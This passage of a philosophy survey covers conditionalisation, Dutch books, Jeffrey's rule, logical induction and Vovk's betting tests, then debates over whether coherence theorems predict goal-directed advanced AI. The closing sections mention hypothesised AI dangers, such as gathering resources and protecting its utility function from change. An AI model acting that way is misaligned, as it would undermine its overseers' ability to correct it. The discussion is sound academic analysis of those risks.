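Both arguments are also about plans made in advance. A cook who still has a probability of 0.4 after a positive result expects 0.4 to be more accurate than 0.6, because under any strictly proper measure people expect their current probability to be the most accurate. A critic who rejects announced rules can therefore accept both theorems and still deny that the cook must carry out yesterday's plan. Wald's argument has the same limit, because it also evaluates policies chosen in advance.

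### The right rule with the wrong model

Conditionalisation also does nothing to correct a mistaken view of the evidence. Catonini and Lanzani study agents that apply Bayes's rule to a wrong *likelihood function*, the function that gives the chance of each signal in each state. In their setting, someone offers the agent one bet on the state after each possible discovery. They prove two results:

- An agent avoids a sure loss if and only if it updates by Bayes's rule, even if its likelihoods are wrong. (This fails for agents that consider a state possible after evidence that actually rules it out.)
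- An agent avoids a set of bets that lose on average in every state if and only if it also uses the correct likelihoods.

For the second result, the agent needs a *lexicographic prior*, which is an ordered list of priors. When something happens that the earlier priors gave zero probability, the agent uses the first prior in the list that gave it a positive probability.

Another cook also begins at 0.4 but thinks the test is worthless. This cook conditionalises correctly and so stays at 0.4 after either result. In fact, the test is positive for three quarters of spoiled deliveries and one third of fresh ones. A bookmaker buys a ticket on spoiled mushrooms from the cook for $0.41 after a positive result, and sells the cook one for $0.39 after a negative result. The cook expects to gain a cent each time.

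| | Positive | Negative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled | −$0.59 | +$0.61 | −$0.29 |
| Fresh | +$0.41 | −$0.39 | −$0.12 |

The cook loses on average whether the mushrooms are spoiled or fresh, but sometimes wins, so this isn't a Dutch book in the usual sense. With the correct likelihoods, this couldn't happen with any prior. If every bet looked favourable after its own signal, the bets' average payoff across the two states, weighted by the prior, would be positive, so the bets couldn't lose on average in both.

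Catonini and Lanzani apply their results to people who overlook how pieces of evidence are connected. In a variant of the Monty Hall game, for example, a bookmaker can offer terms that look good to someone who thinks the remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize, but that lose on average because of how the host chooses which door to open. A single player may come out ahead, but a large population of such players, or one who plays many times, will almost certainly lose.

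This kind of loss does not show that the second cook is irrational in the way the stubborn cook is. The stubborn cook loses even to a bookmaker who knows nothing the cook doesn't know, whereas exploiting the second cook requires a better idea of how the test works. That idea need not be perfect. Catonini and Lanzani show that the bookmaker can exploit the cook if the gap between their beliefs is large enough compared with the bookmaker's own error. The second cook's prices are consistent with each other and change as they should, so the cook could stop the losses only by learning how accurate the test is.

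## Learning that does not fit the standard model

The cook's test always came back positive or negative, and the cook always knew which. The Lewis–Teller argument for conditionalisation depends on both facts and on the cook having planned a response to each result. But people often learn something if one possibility is true and nothing otherwise, or aren't sure what they saw, or change their minds just by thinking.

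### When silence is evidence

Suppose a delivery of mushrooms is equally likely to be fresh or spoiled. If it is fresh, the supplier phones the cook to say so. If it is spoiled, nobody calls, and the cook infers nothing from the silence. Someone then offers the cook a bet that pays $3 if the mushrooms are fresh and loses $2 if they are spoiled.

After a call, the cook is certain of winning and accepts the bet. Without a call, the cook still thinks the chances are even, so the bet has an expected gain of $0.50 and the cook also accepts.

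| | Fresh | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the silence | +$3 | −$2 |
| Accept only after a call | +$3 | $0 |

Ignoring the silence is a dominated strategy, even though the cook has conditioned on everything they thought they had learned. The two possible lessons are "the mushrooms are fresh" and one that rules nothing out. These don't form a partition, because both are true when the mushrooms are fresh.

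A bookmaker can also make a Dutch book against this cook. The cook's probability for fresh mushrooms is 0.5 today. Tomorrow it will be 1 if they are fresh and 0.5 if they are spoiled, for an average of 0.75. Today the cook sells a $1 ticket on fresh mushrooms for $0.50 and bets $0.25 at even odds that they are fresh. Tomorrow the cook buys the ticket back at the price that then seems fair. If the mushrooms are fresh, the cook loses $0.50 on the ticket and wins $0.25 on the bet. If they are spoiled, the cook breaks even on the ticket and loses the $0.25 bet. Either way, the cook loses $0.25 overall.

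The repair is to condition on "nobody called". The probability of fresh mushrooms then falls to zero, and the cook turns the bet down.

Conditioning can work even when the possible lessons overlap. Catonini and Lanzani describe Larry, who wants to watch fireworks at a secret location, which could be the main square, the marina or the park. A different bus goes to each, and he takes whichever comes first. The order of the buses has nothing to do with where the fireworks are. If he thought the three places equally likely and finds the square empty, he should now think the marina and the park equally likely. Conditioning on "not at the square" gives this answer, even though "not at the marina" might also have been true.

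Conditioning on a lesson's content works if the chance of receiving that lesson is the same in every state where it is true. This condition holds for Larry but fails for the cook, whose empty lesson is true in both states yet comes only when the mushrooms are spoiled.

### Agents that cannot tell what they have learned

The cook can make the repair only if they notice that nobody called. Internalist philosophers hold that an agent's evidence always settles what that evidence is, which externalists deny.

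Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, showed that Greaves and Wallace's accuracy argument covers only agents who are certain that they will learn a proposition exactly when it is true. Someone about to turn on the radio might not meet this condition, because they might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it might also be raining there without the radio reporting it. The same problem arises if, as an internalist could say, the listener really learns only that the radio reported rain, since static might make them miss a report. It arises again if the internalist says that the listener learns only about their own experience, since people fail to notice details of their experience, such as a slight pause in the reporter's voice.

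Schoenfield proved that, in general, the plan that maximises expected accuracy is to condition on "I learned P" instead of on P. The agent always learns exactly one strongest proposition, so "I learned P", "I learned Q" and the rest form a partition, and Greaves and Wallace's proof applies to them. The drawback is that anyone who learns P must become certain that they learned it. An externalist who rejects this has to give up the idea that rational updating maximises expected accuracy.

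Externalists often use the example of a glimpse of a distant clock with no markings. *Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) gives a simple experiment with the same structure, restated here with a clock hand that has four equally likely positions. If the hand is at 1 or 2, the viewer learns only that it isn't at 4. If it is at 3 or 4, the viewer learns only that it isn't at 1. Conditioning on either fact leaves three positions, so the probability that the hand is at 2 or 3 rises from 1/2 to 2/3 wherever the hand is. A bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the hand is at 2 or 3 from the viewer for $0.50 beforehand and sell it back for $0.67 afterwards.

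Gallow credits Salow with the general result that externalists who conditionalise can design experiments that are certain to make them as confident as they like in a claim, whether or not it is true. Gallow agrees that this isn't rational inquiry, but concludes that externalists should give up conditionalisation, not externalism. Gallow's replacement is the most accurate of the rules that externalists should regard as genuinely available.

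In the clock case, at least, the viewer can avoid the loss without knowing which lesson they received, by keeping the probability of "2 or 3" at 1/2 whatever they see.

Internalists can also question whether such cases arise. In another of Gallow's examples, you try to sneak a look under one of three cups to find a ball. You might learn that it isn't under cup 1, or that it isn't under cup 2, and these lessons overlap. But if you can also tell how your probabilities have changed, and you trust that you updated correctly, you can work out which lesson you received. An externalist case therefore seems to need an agent who can't tell what its own probabilities are or who doubts that it updates correctly. *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality* notes that some writers assume that every such agent has evidence of its own irrationality. Schwarz, who wrote the paper, finds this assumption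 puzzling at first but thinks it makes sense.

The same dispute arises over the betting argument. A speaker at the Jowett Society (2018), a philosophy society in Oxford, derived the exact conditions under which a plan for updating is immune to Dutch books over time. They argued that the betting defence of conditionalisation is in tension with the view that evidence can include facts about the outside world. Zendejas Medina (2023) observes in *Just as Planned* that the accuracy and Dutch book arguments both seem to imply that one can never be rationally uncertain about one's evidence, which is a surprisingly strong conclusion.

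One reply is that Schoenfield's theorem compares the results of following different rules, whereas an agent can only try to follow one. Someone who misjudges what they saw of the clock will condition on the wrong proposition whichever rule they try to follow. But this reply is weak for agents who seldom make such mistakes, because if the measure of inaccuracy has an upper limit, a small enough chance of error adds less expected inaccuracy than Schoenfield's rule removes.

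### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Suppose the cook reads a test strip in poor light and ends up 80% sure that it is positive. The cook hasn't learned either result for certain, so there is nothing obvious to condition on. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed averaging the two conditional probabilities, using the new probability *q* of a positive result as the weight:

new P(H) = *q* × P(H given E) + (1 − *q*) × P(H given not E)

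In the Lewis–Teller argument, the cook's probability that the mushrooms were spoiled was 0.6 given a positive result and 0.2 given a negative one. If the new probability of a positive result is *q* = 0.8, Jeffrey's rule gives a new probability of (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.52 that the mushrooms are spoiled. When *q* is 1, the rule is ordinary conditionalisation.

The rule assumes *rigidity*, meaning the experience changes the probability of E but not the probabilities of other things given E. If the cook leans in to read the strip and smells something sour, rigidity fails, because the probability of spoilage given a positive test is now higher than 0.6.

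Brian Skyrms gave two conditions under which breaking Jeffrey's rule exposes an agent to a Dutch book. The first is Reflection, the principle that an agent should defer to its own later probabilities. The second is that, given the true test result, the cook's confidence in that result doesn't change the probability of spoilage. Suppose the cook will end up 80% sure of a positive result. By Reflection, today's probability of a positive result, given that the cook will be 80% sure, is 0.8. By the second condition, the probability of spoilage is still 0.6 if the result is positive and 0.2 if it is negative. Today's probability of spoilage, given that the cook will be 80% sure, is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, and by Reflection the cook must move to 0.52. A cook who planned to move to 0.45 would face the Lewis–Teller trades again, with "the cook ends up 80% sure" as the condition of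 the bet.

Accuracy gives less support. Leitgeb and Pettigrew found that Jeffrey's rule violates their accuracy norm unless rigidity is added as a separate assumption.

Jeffrey's rule also makes the order of the evidence matter. Suppose claims A and B each start at 50%, with a 30% chance that both are true and a 30% chance that neither is. If one clue raises B to 60% and a second then raises A to 60%, B ends up at about 61.5%. If the clues arrive in the opposite order, A ends up at about 61.5% and B at 60%.

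Jeffrey's own remedy was to describe a clue by its strength instead of by the probability it leads to. *Radical Probabilism* (Demski, 2020) illustrates this with an artefact that aliens might have made. A metallurgist's tests favour an Earthly origin by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist's study of its style favours aliens by 2 to 1. If the judgements are independent, they together favour Earth by 2 to 1. Someone who began with odds of 3 to 1 for Earth moves to 6 to 1, whichever expert reports first.

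Jeffrey's rule lets the cook update using only the 80%. A critic may say that the cook is certain of something, such as how the strip looked, and should condition on that instead. Jeffrey doubted that we can ever state a proposition that we are fully certain of and that accounts for the 80%. Even if the cook could state one, conditioning on it would require a prior probability for every way that poor light can make a strip look.

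### Changes of mind with no visible cause

John Wentworth gives the example of a bookmaker with a private source of information. The bookmaker wastes nothing by changing the odds whenever news arrives, even though someone who can't see the source sees no reason for the changes.

A single unexplained change in probability proves very little. Suppose the cook goes to bed with a probability of 0.4 that the mushrooms are spoiled and wakes up with 0.9. This fits conditionalisation if there was a one-in-ten chance of hidden news during the night that would raise the probability to 0.9, and the lack of such news would lower it to about 0.344. The expected probability is still 0.4.

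*The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2024) generalises this to sequences of forecasts. A forecaster publishes probabilities for every pattern of dry and rainy days ahead. The next morning the forecaster knows whether it rained and also has new data from weather stations around the world, so yesterday's conditional probabilities are out of date. Vovk proves that if no forecast gives zero probability to any pattern, any sequence of such forecasts could have come from conditioning on hidden information. Nobody can therefore show from the record alone that the forecaster is incoherent.

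An agent's full range of possible later opinions is more informative. According to *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024), a prior and a set of possible posteriors fit a model of conditioning if and only if they satisfy a general form of Reflection. Under this condition, the cook above could wake up with a credence of 0.9, but couldn't be certain beforehand of doing so.

Jeffrey went further and denied that there must be any hidden evidence. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he says he isn't a Bayesian if that means always updating by conditioning. Demski develops this view, which Jeffrey called radical probabilism. An agent that doesn't know how it will respond to something isn't open to the Lewis–Teller book, so it may revise its opinions in almost any way. But its present probability for any claim must still equal the probability it expects, on average, to have later, as Reflection also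 implies.

The proof needs a ticket that pays tomorrow's price of another ticket. Suppose the cook prices a ticket on spoiled mushrooms at $0.40 today but expects tomorrow's price to average $0.50. The cook will then pay $0.50 today for a second ticket that pays tomorrow's price of the mushroom ticket. The bookmaker sells the cook this second ticket and buys the mushroom ticket from the cook for $0.40. Tomorrow the bookmaker pays the cook the new price and sells back the mushroom ticket at that same price. The cook loses $0.10 whatever the new price is. The bookmaker needs to know only today's prices and the cook's average forecast, not any rule for updating.

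Demski adds that an agent shouldn't predictably depart from its conditional probabilities either. Suppose it will find out whether E is true. Its probability for H after learning E may turn out higher or lower than its current probability for H given E, but it should expect the two to be equal on average.

The rule about expected later belief fails in the same cases as Reflection, such as the drug taker's. Demski accepts this and says that an agent should trust only later beliefs that come from a sound process of reasoning. But betting can't determine which processes are sound, so the rule holds only for agents that already have good reason to trust themselves.

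Demski asks more of an agent than conditionalisation does in another respect, because the agent's opinions must eventually settle down. An agent might be certain that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and think the two equally likely. If the coin is fair, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely many times. Each time, the next toss raises the agent's probability for one of the hypotheses from 1/2 to 2/3. A trader who buys a ticket on one hypothesis whenever its price is at or below $0.40, and sells whenever it is at or above $0.60, makes at least $0.20 on each swing.

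This isn't an ordinary Dutch book, because a trader who doesn't know that the coin is fair can't be sure the price will rise again and may be left holding a losing ticket. The agent is certain that the coin isn't fair and that its own opinion will settle. The objection to the agent is that it never learns from its repeated reversals.

### Mathematics not yet worked out

Long calculations are the clearest example of how people can change their minds without new evidence. But the usual laws of probability require reasoners to give every mathematical truth, including Fermat's Last Theorem, a probability of 1 from the start, and no real reasoner can always do that.

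Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker standard in *Logical Induction* (2016). Each day, a theorem prover publishes more proofs and a reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 on each of a growing list of mathematical claims. A trader is any strategy for buying and selling at those prices that a computer can carry out in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A gain or loss counts as possible on a given day if the proofs published by then do not rule it out. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses never exceed some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no trader exploits.

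Suppose that on day *n* the reasoner prices the claim that the 10ⁿ-th digit of pi is even. No known method is fast enough for an efficient trader to calculate these digits. But if half of the claims turn out true and the reasoner always prices them at $0.70, a trader can sell it one ticket at a time, waiting for each to be settled before selling the next. After 1,000 tickets, the trader has made about $200. A logical inductor therefore has to learn to price these claims at about $0.50, as long as no efficient strategy can find a pattern in the digits. If an efficient program could calculate the digits, the reasoner would have to learn to price each claim correctly on the day it comes up.

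Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. Their program gives every efficient trader a limited budget and merges them into one big trader. Each day it searches for prices at which the big trader can make almost no profit, whatever the truth turns out to be.

A logical inductor's prices converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. The trader who profits from endless swings in a reasoner's prices now counts against that reasoner, even if the trader doesn't know that a swing will come, because the trader risks only $0.40 for unbounded gains.

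The drawback is that the standard allows any finite number of mistakes. A logical inductor might one day price a claim at $0.60 and its negation at $0.60, and a trader who sold it both tickets would make a sure $0.20. This is an ordinary Dutch book, but it doesn't violate the standard unless such opportunities keep recurring. The standard also doesn't guarantee how soon the mistakes will stop, and it gives little guidance on a single question that no proof will ever settle. It protects an agent that must bet today on one hard theorem much less than de Finetti's theorem protects an agent that knows all of mathematics.

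### Forgetting and unforeseen possibilities

Conditionalisation never makes a certainty uncertain again, so it can't describe forgetting. Suppose the spaghetti eater pays $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if tonight's meal is spaghetti, then sells it for $0.10 after forgetting what they ate. They lose $0.90 for certain, though both prices are reasonable given what they know at the time. They could avoid the loss by keeping a diary, or simply by declining to trade.

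New possibilities cause the opposite problem. Suppose the cook gives spoiled mushrooms a probability of 0.4 and fresh ones 0.6, then realises that the delivery might be a poisonous lookalike. A natural response is to give the lookalike some probability and keep the old odds between spoiled and fresh. If the lookalike gets 0.10, spoiled mushrooms get 0.36 and fresh ones 0.54. But no earlier bet determines the 0.10, because the cook had never considered the lookalike and so had no price for a bet on it. The old odds may also need to change if the discovery casts doubt on how the cook tells fresh mushrooms from spoiled ones.

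Demski quotes a related case from Yudkowsky. Someone puts the odds against a hypothesis at a quadrillion to one, then sees evidence that favours it by a billion to one. Conditionalisation leaves the odds at a million to one against. Yudkowsky would instead question the original odds, since people with sensible priors should almost never see such strong evidence for something so improbable. Lewis, too, allowed that people should sometimes revise their beliefs after a conceptual discovery.

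### Testing forecasts by betting against them

A record of forecasts can give strong evidence that something is wrong, even if it can't prove incoherence. Vovk measures this evidence with a betting game. A sceptic starts with one unit of money. Each day the forecaster announces probabilities for everything still to come, and the sceptic can buy or sell tickets at prices equal to those probabilities. The next day, after seeing the weather, the forecaster announces new prices, and the sceptic closes the old positions at those prices and takes new ones. The sceptic may never go into debt.

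Suppose the forecaster says every Monday that the chance of rain on Friday is 50%, and every Tuesday raises it to 60%. The sceptic puts all their money into Friday tickets each Monday and sells them on Tuesday, making 20% a week. After 17 weeks they have about 22 times what they started with. If the forecaster had been conditioning correctly on hidden information, the sceptic would have had at most a one in twenty chance of ever multiplying their money by 20. Bad luck becomes a less plausible explanation for the forecaster's record as the sceptic's money grows.

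The sceptic needn't know how the forecaster thinks, so the game can test forecasters that have no rule for updating or won't reveal it. It works best when bets eventually pay out. If all evidence is uncertain, as Jeffrey held, the bets may never be settled. Vovk compares the tickets in that case to company shares, whose prices can keep changing forever without a final settlement.

Vovk also uses the game to defend expected utility as a guide to action. Suppose an agent makes a decision every day for 10,000 days, always choosing the option with the lowest expected loss under that day's forecast. Each decision leads to a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the next seven days' weather. Then the sceptic has a strategy which ensures that either the sceptic multiplies their money by at least 20, or the agent's total loss is less than 916 (about 0.09 a day) above that of any rival series of decisions.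 The theorem doesn't assume that the forecaster conditionalises.

The short horizon is essential. If every decision depended on whether it rained on the last day, and the forecaster correctly put the chance of rain at 40%, the agent would bet on dry weather 10,000 times and have a 40% chance of losing all of those bets.

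## Which outcomes and resources the agent is assumed to value

All the arguments so far assume that we know what the agent cares about. The diner who paid a penny and got back the same slice of mushroom pizza lost something only because they cared about nothing but slices and pennies. If they also enjoyed the trading itself, it may have been worth the penny.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a similar example in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). A tourist pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the only possible outcomes are the three cities, the tourist's preferences are circular and have cost them $150. But if an outcome is everything that happens during the day, the tourist may prefer a round trip to $150.

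### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah presented a recipe, which others had noticed before, for describing any behaviour at all as maximising a utility function. Let *h* be everything an agent has seen and done so far, and let *a* be an action it could take now. Then define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

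The tourist scores one point for each ticket they buy, or three in total. If there are only three decisions, turning down any ticket would lower the score. The recipe needs a small change if the agent can get more offers by departing from its usual behaviour. For example, if refusing the first ticket led to ten more offers, the tourist could give up one point now and collect ten later. We can prevent this by awarding no points for anything the agent does after its first departure.

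The recipe works equally well for the job candidate who pays the dean and the contestant with Allais's preferences. If outcomes can be whole histories, no series of actual choices violates expected utility theory.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still holds. Shah regards it as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, but ten utilities are enough to determine the choice in every pair and between any two lotteries over those outcomes. These utilities strongly restrict an agent's choices if the same outcomes keep coming up. But if the outcomes are whole histories, each happens only once, so utilities that fit the agent's past choices don't restrict any of its future choices.

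An obvious repair is to define outcomes as states of the world at a single moment. According to Ngo, one problem is that this excludes some reasonable goals. For example, an author might want at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in any one year might not show whether this has happened, because people may have lost or forged the records.

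Another problem is that exact states don't recur. The tourist who returns to San Francisco is older and remembers San Jose. We usually ignore such differences, but the axioms allow an agent to care about them, and even to care enormously about the pattern of static on a television. Ngo later lost confidence in the precise definitions behind this discussion but still stood by its general argument. No coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states instead of histories.

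### Coherence without goals

Some writers on AI safety used coherence to predict what very capable machines would be like. They reasoned that a machine much smarter than us would have removed any inconsistency we could notice, so it would look to us like an expected utility maximiser. They also expected such a machine to be dangerous, for example because it would gather resources and protect its utility function from change.

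Shah objects that these dangers come from goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes such behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A robot that only twitches and a program that always picks the option labelled "A" aren't goal-directed, yet the recipe gives each of them a utility function that it maximises. So we can't conclude that a machine has goals just because it maximises expected utility for some function.

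Shah also considers a machine that can predict everything with certainty. It would presumably be no less dangerous, but it would never face a lottery, so Independence and Continuity would not constrain it. It would only have to rank outcomes consistently, and it is hard to see how a threat to humanity could follow from that alone.

Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, but the reasons for expecting this are facts about what people want to build, not theorems about preferences.

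In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound. But he thinks that if an agent is worth modelling as an expected utility maximiser, this suggests it has goals, even though merely being able to model it that way may show nothing.

A utility function doesn't help us predict the program that always picks "A", because we need to know the program's habit before we can write the function down. But if we know that someone wants to reach Berkeley by noon as cheaply as possible, we can predict that they will look for a bus if the trains stop running, even if we have never seen them take one.

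### Assuming that the agent wants a resource

Wentworth replies to Shah that the theorems have content when we apply them as intended. They assume that the agent generally wants more of some resource, such as money, and we infer its other preferences from what it uses the resource for. If the agent could have reached the same outcome with less of the resource in every possible case, it has wasted some. The agent needn't want the resource for its own sake. Robert, the hospital administrator, wanted money only to save lives.

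With this assumption, the theorems make predictions that could be false. Wentworth expects them to apply to a bacterium swimming in search of food, because even a bacterium has to use limited resources efficiently. If the predictions failed, we would learn something about bacteria or the pressures that shaped them, and perhaps how to find a better theorem.

The assumption also lets us test whether a tourist enjoys the trip or has circular preferences between the cities. Suppose a day pass covers the same three journeys for $120. A tourist who enjoys the trip will buy the pass. A short-sighted tourist with circular preferences will turn it down, because it would only return them to San Francisco with less money, but will then pay $50 for each journey, $30 more in total than the pass. The extra $30 is wasted only if the tourist doesn't care how they spend the money, since someone who enjoyed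 buying single tickets would have a reason to refuse the pass.

Shah agrees that coherence theorems are informative if we assume all of the following:

- There is a resource.
- The agent has no preferences about how the resource is used.
- The agent has preferences about other things that it can affect by using the resource.

Shah argues that the conclusions depend largely on these assumptions. The twitching robot runs down its battery, but this is a waste only if the robot wanted the charge for something else. In some cases, such as the bacterium's, it may be obvious what the resource is. Shah objects to arguments about intelligent machines in general that rely on such assumptions without stating them.

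Wentworth accepts that the theorems don't show that an agent wants resources, but he thinks there is a strong separate argument that any agent with a large effect on the world will want them, because they are useful for so many purposes. He would also like a theorem that derives resources instead of assuming them. His rough idea is that an agent makes decisions in many nearly separate settings, and that a resource is the small amount of information that connects them. Robert's budget fits this description, since what he spends on one programme affects the others only through the money that is left.

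### Which differences between outcomes may count

*Money-Pump Arguments* deals with triviality by restricting outcomes instead of assuming a resource. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain.

It is presumably rational to enjoy a train ride, so being in San Francisco after a pleasant day out is a different outcome from never having left, and the tourist who likes the trip is not open to criticism. The job candidate might refuse to pay $20 for contract A on the grounds that paying is worse when they could have kept A for free. But Gustafsson holds that it is irrational to care about this difference for its own sake, so under the rule it does not make the outcomes distinct, and the candidate is still open to criticism.

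The rule also helps with preferences that seem impossible to exploit. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. They also prefer mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. We can remove this cycle by counting "home when the alternative is Rome" and "home when the alternative is mountaineering" as different outcomes.

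But suppose the person also prefers mountaineering to "home when the only alternative is Rome". The preferences are then cyclic again, but nobody can use them to build a money pump, because nobody can offer a choice between mountaineering and staying at home when the only alternative is Rome. Gustafsson replies that the person may rationally care about cowardice, but not about the list of alternatives as such. The relevant outcome is therefore "home without being a coward". Someone could face a choice between that and mountaineering, so a money pump is possible.

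The coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. If rationality requires indifference in the first two cases, the rule wrongly treats one lump and three as the same outcome. Gustafsson answers that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps don't. One lump and two therefore count as different outcomes.

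A drawback of the rule is that we have to decide what it is reasonable to care about before we can apply the axioms. Many people would think it reasonable to keep a promise to a friend who has died, even when breaking it would hurt nobody, but Gustafsson thinks it unreasonable to stick to a plan merely because one made it. The axioms don't settle which concerns are reasonable, so a critic who disagrees with Gustafsson about that can accept every axiom and still disagree about which behaviour violates them. The rule also covers only what an agent may rationally care about, so we can't use it to predict whether a particular machine will care about television static.

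### From "ought to be coherent" to "will be coherent"

Shah's recipe lets an observer describe every agent as coherent, even one that is incoherent by its own standards. Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to change is a separate question, as is whether anything will actually change it.

Grace gives the example of an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could say that the program just likes agreeing to offers. But if its behaviour really comes from preferences for a better membership and for saving money, which it weighs differently in each comparison, then it is giving away money it would prefer to keep and has a reason to change.

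Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit and talk, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The second car is likely to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

A reason to change doesn't guarantee that an agent will. Grace describes three ways it might happen: the agent may reform itself, its designers or a selection process may make it more coherent, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists roughly what an agent needs in order to reform itself:

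- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It can alter its own preferences.

Even the third condition can fail. Suppose an agent treats an apple as worth $1 in some trades and $2 in others. It buys an apple for $2 and sells it for $1, losing a dollar through two trades it considered fair. It could conclude that its prices are wrong, or that losing a dollar doesn't matter. To rule out the second conclusion, we must assume that it cares more about keeping the dollar than about keeping its prices.

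The pressure to become coherent may also be weak. As Grace notes, hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution haven't stopped people from making Allais's choices.

Grace nevertheless expects the pressure toward coherence to make agents more goal-directed on average. Suppose an agent is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it becomes coherent, it is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. It will then want much the same things as before but waste less in pursuing them. Grace offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and it applies only to agents that already have something like preferences. Shah accepts that such pressure could turn weak goals into strong ones, but denies that coherence alone could give goals to an intelligent system that had none.

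Defenders of the original prediction reply that training can supply the goals. If developers train an AI system by grading the later results of its actions, they will penalise strategies that waste effort by returning to where they started. This is a good reason to expect some consistency about outcomes, but it depends on the training method rather than the theorems.

Thornley and Hendrycks find a similar gap in the prediction that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. Gustafsson argues that rational agents *should* satisfy the axioms, whereas the prediction is that advanced artificial agents *will* satisfy them. Using his argument to support the prediction means turning his premises about rationality into predictions about machines. One such prediction is that machines with preferential gaps won't adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already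 turned down. Thornley sees no good reason to expect this, since such a machine would lose nothing by following the policy.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales breaks the prediction into separate premises. One is that an agent violating any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is open to a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. Bales thinks this premise lacks support because the argument for Continuity doesn't involve a guaranteed loss. Bales also doubts that advanced systems would necessarily refuse to pay a fixed amount to remove a tiny risk. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects the argument for Completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how a system behaves.

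Another premise is that advanced systems won't be exploitable. The argument is that developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and exploitability makes a system less competent.

Bales adds a premise that makes the prediction useful, though the prediction doesn't strictly need it. The premise is that knowing a system behaves as if it maximises expected utility must help us predict what it will do. Shah's recipe shows how this can fail, since a utility function that merely records a system's behaviour doesn't help us predict anything new. Bales concludes that working out what goals, if any, such systems are likely to develop may sometimes matter more than finding a formal model of how they decide.
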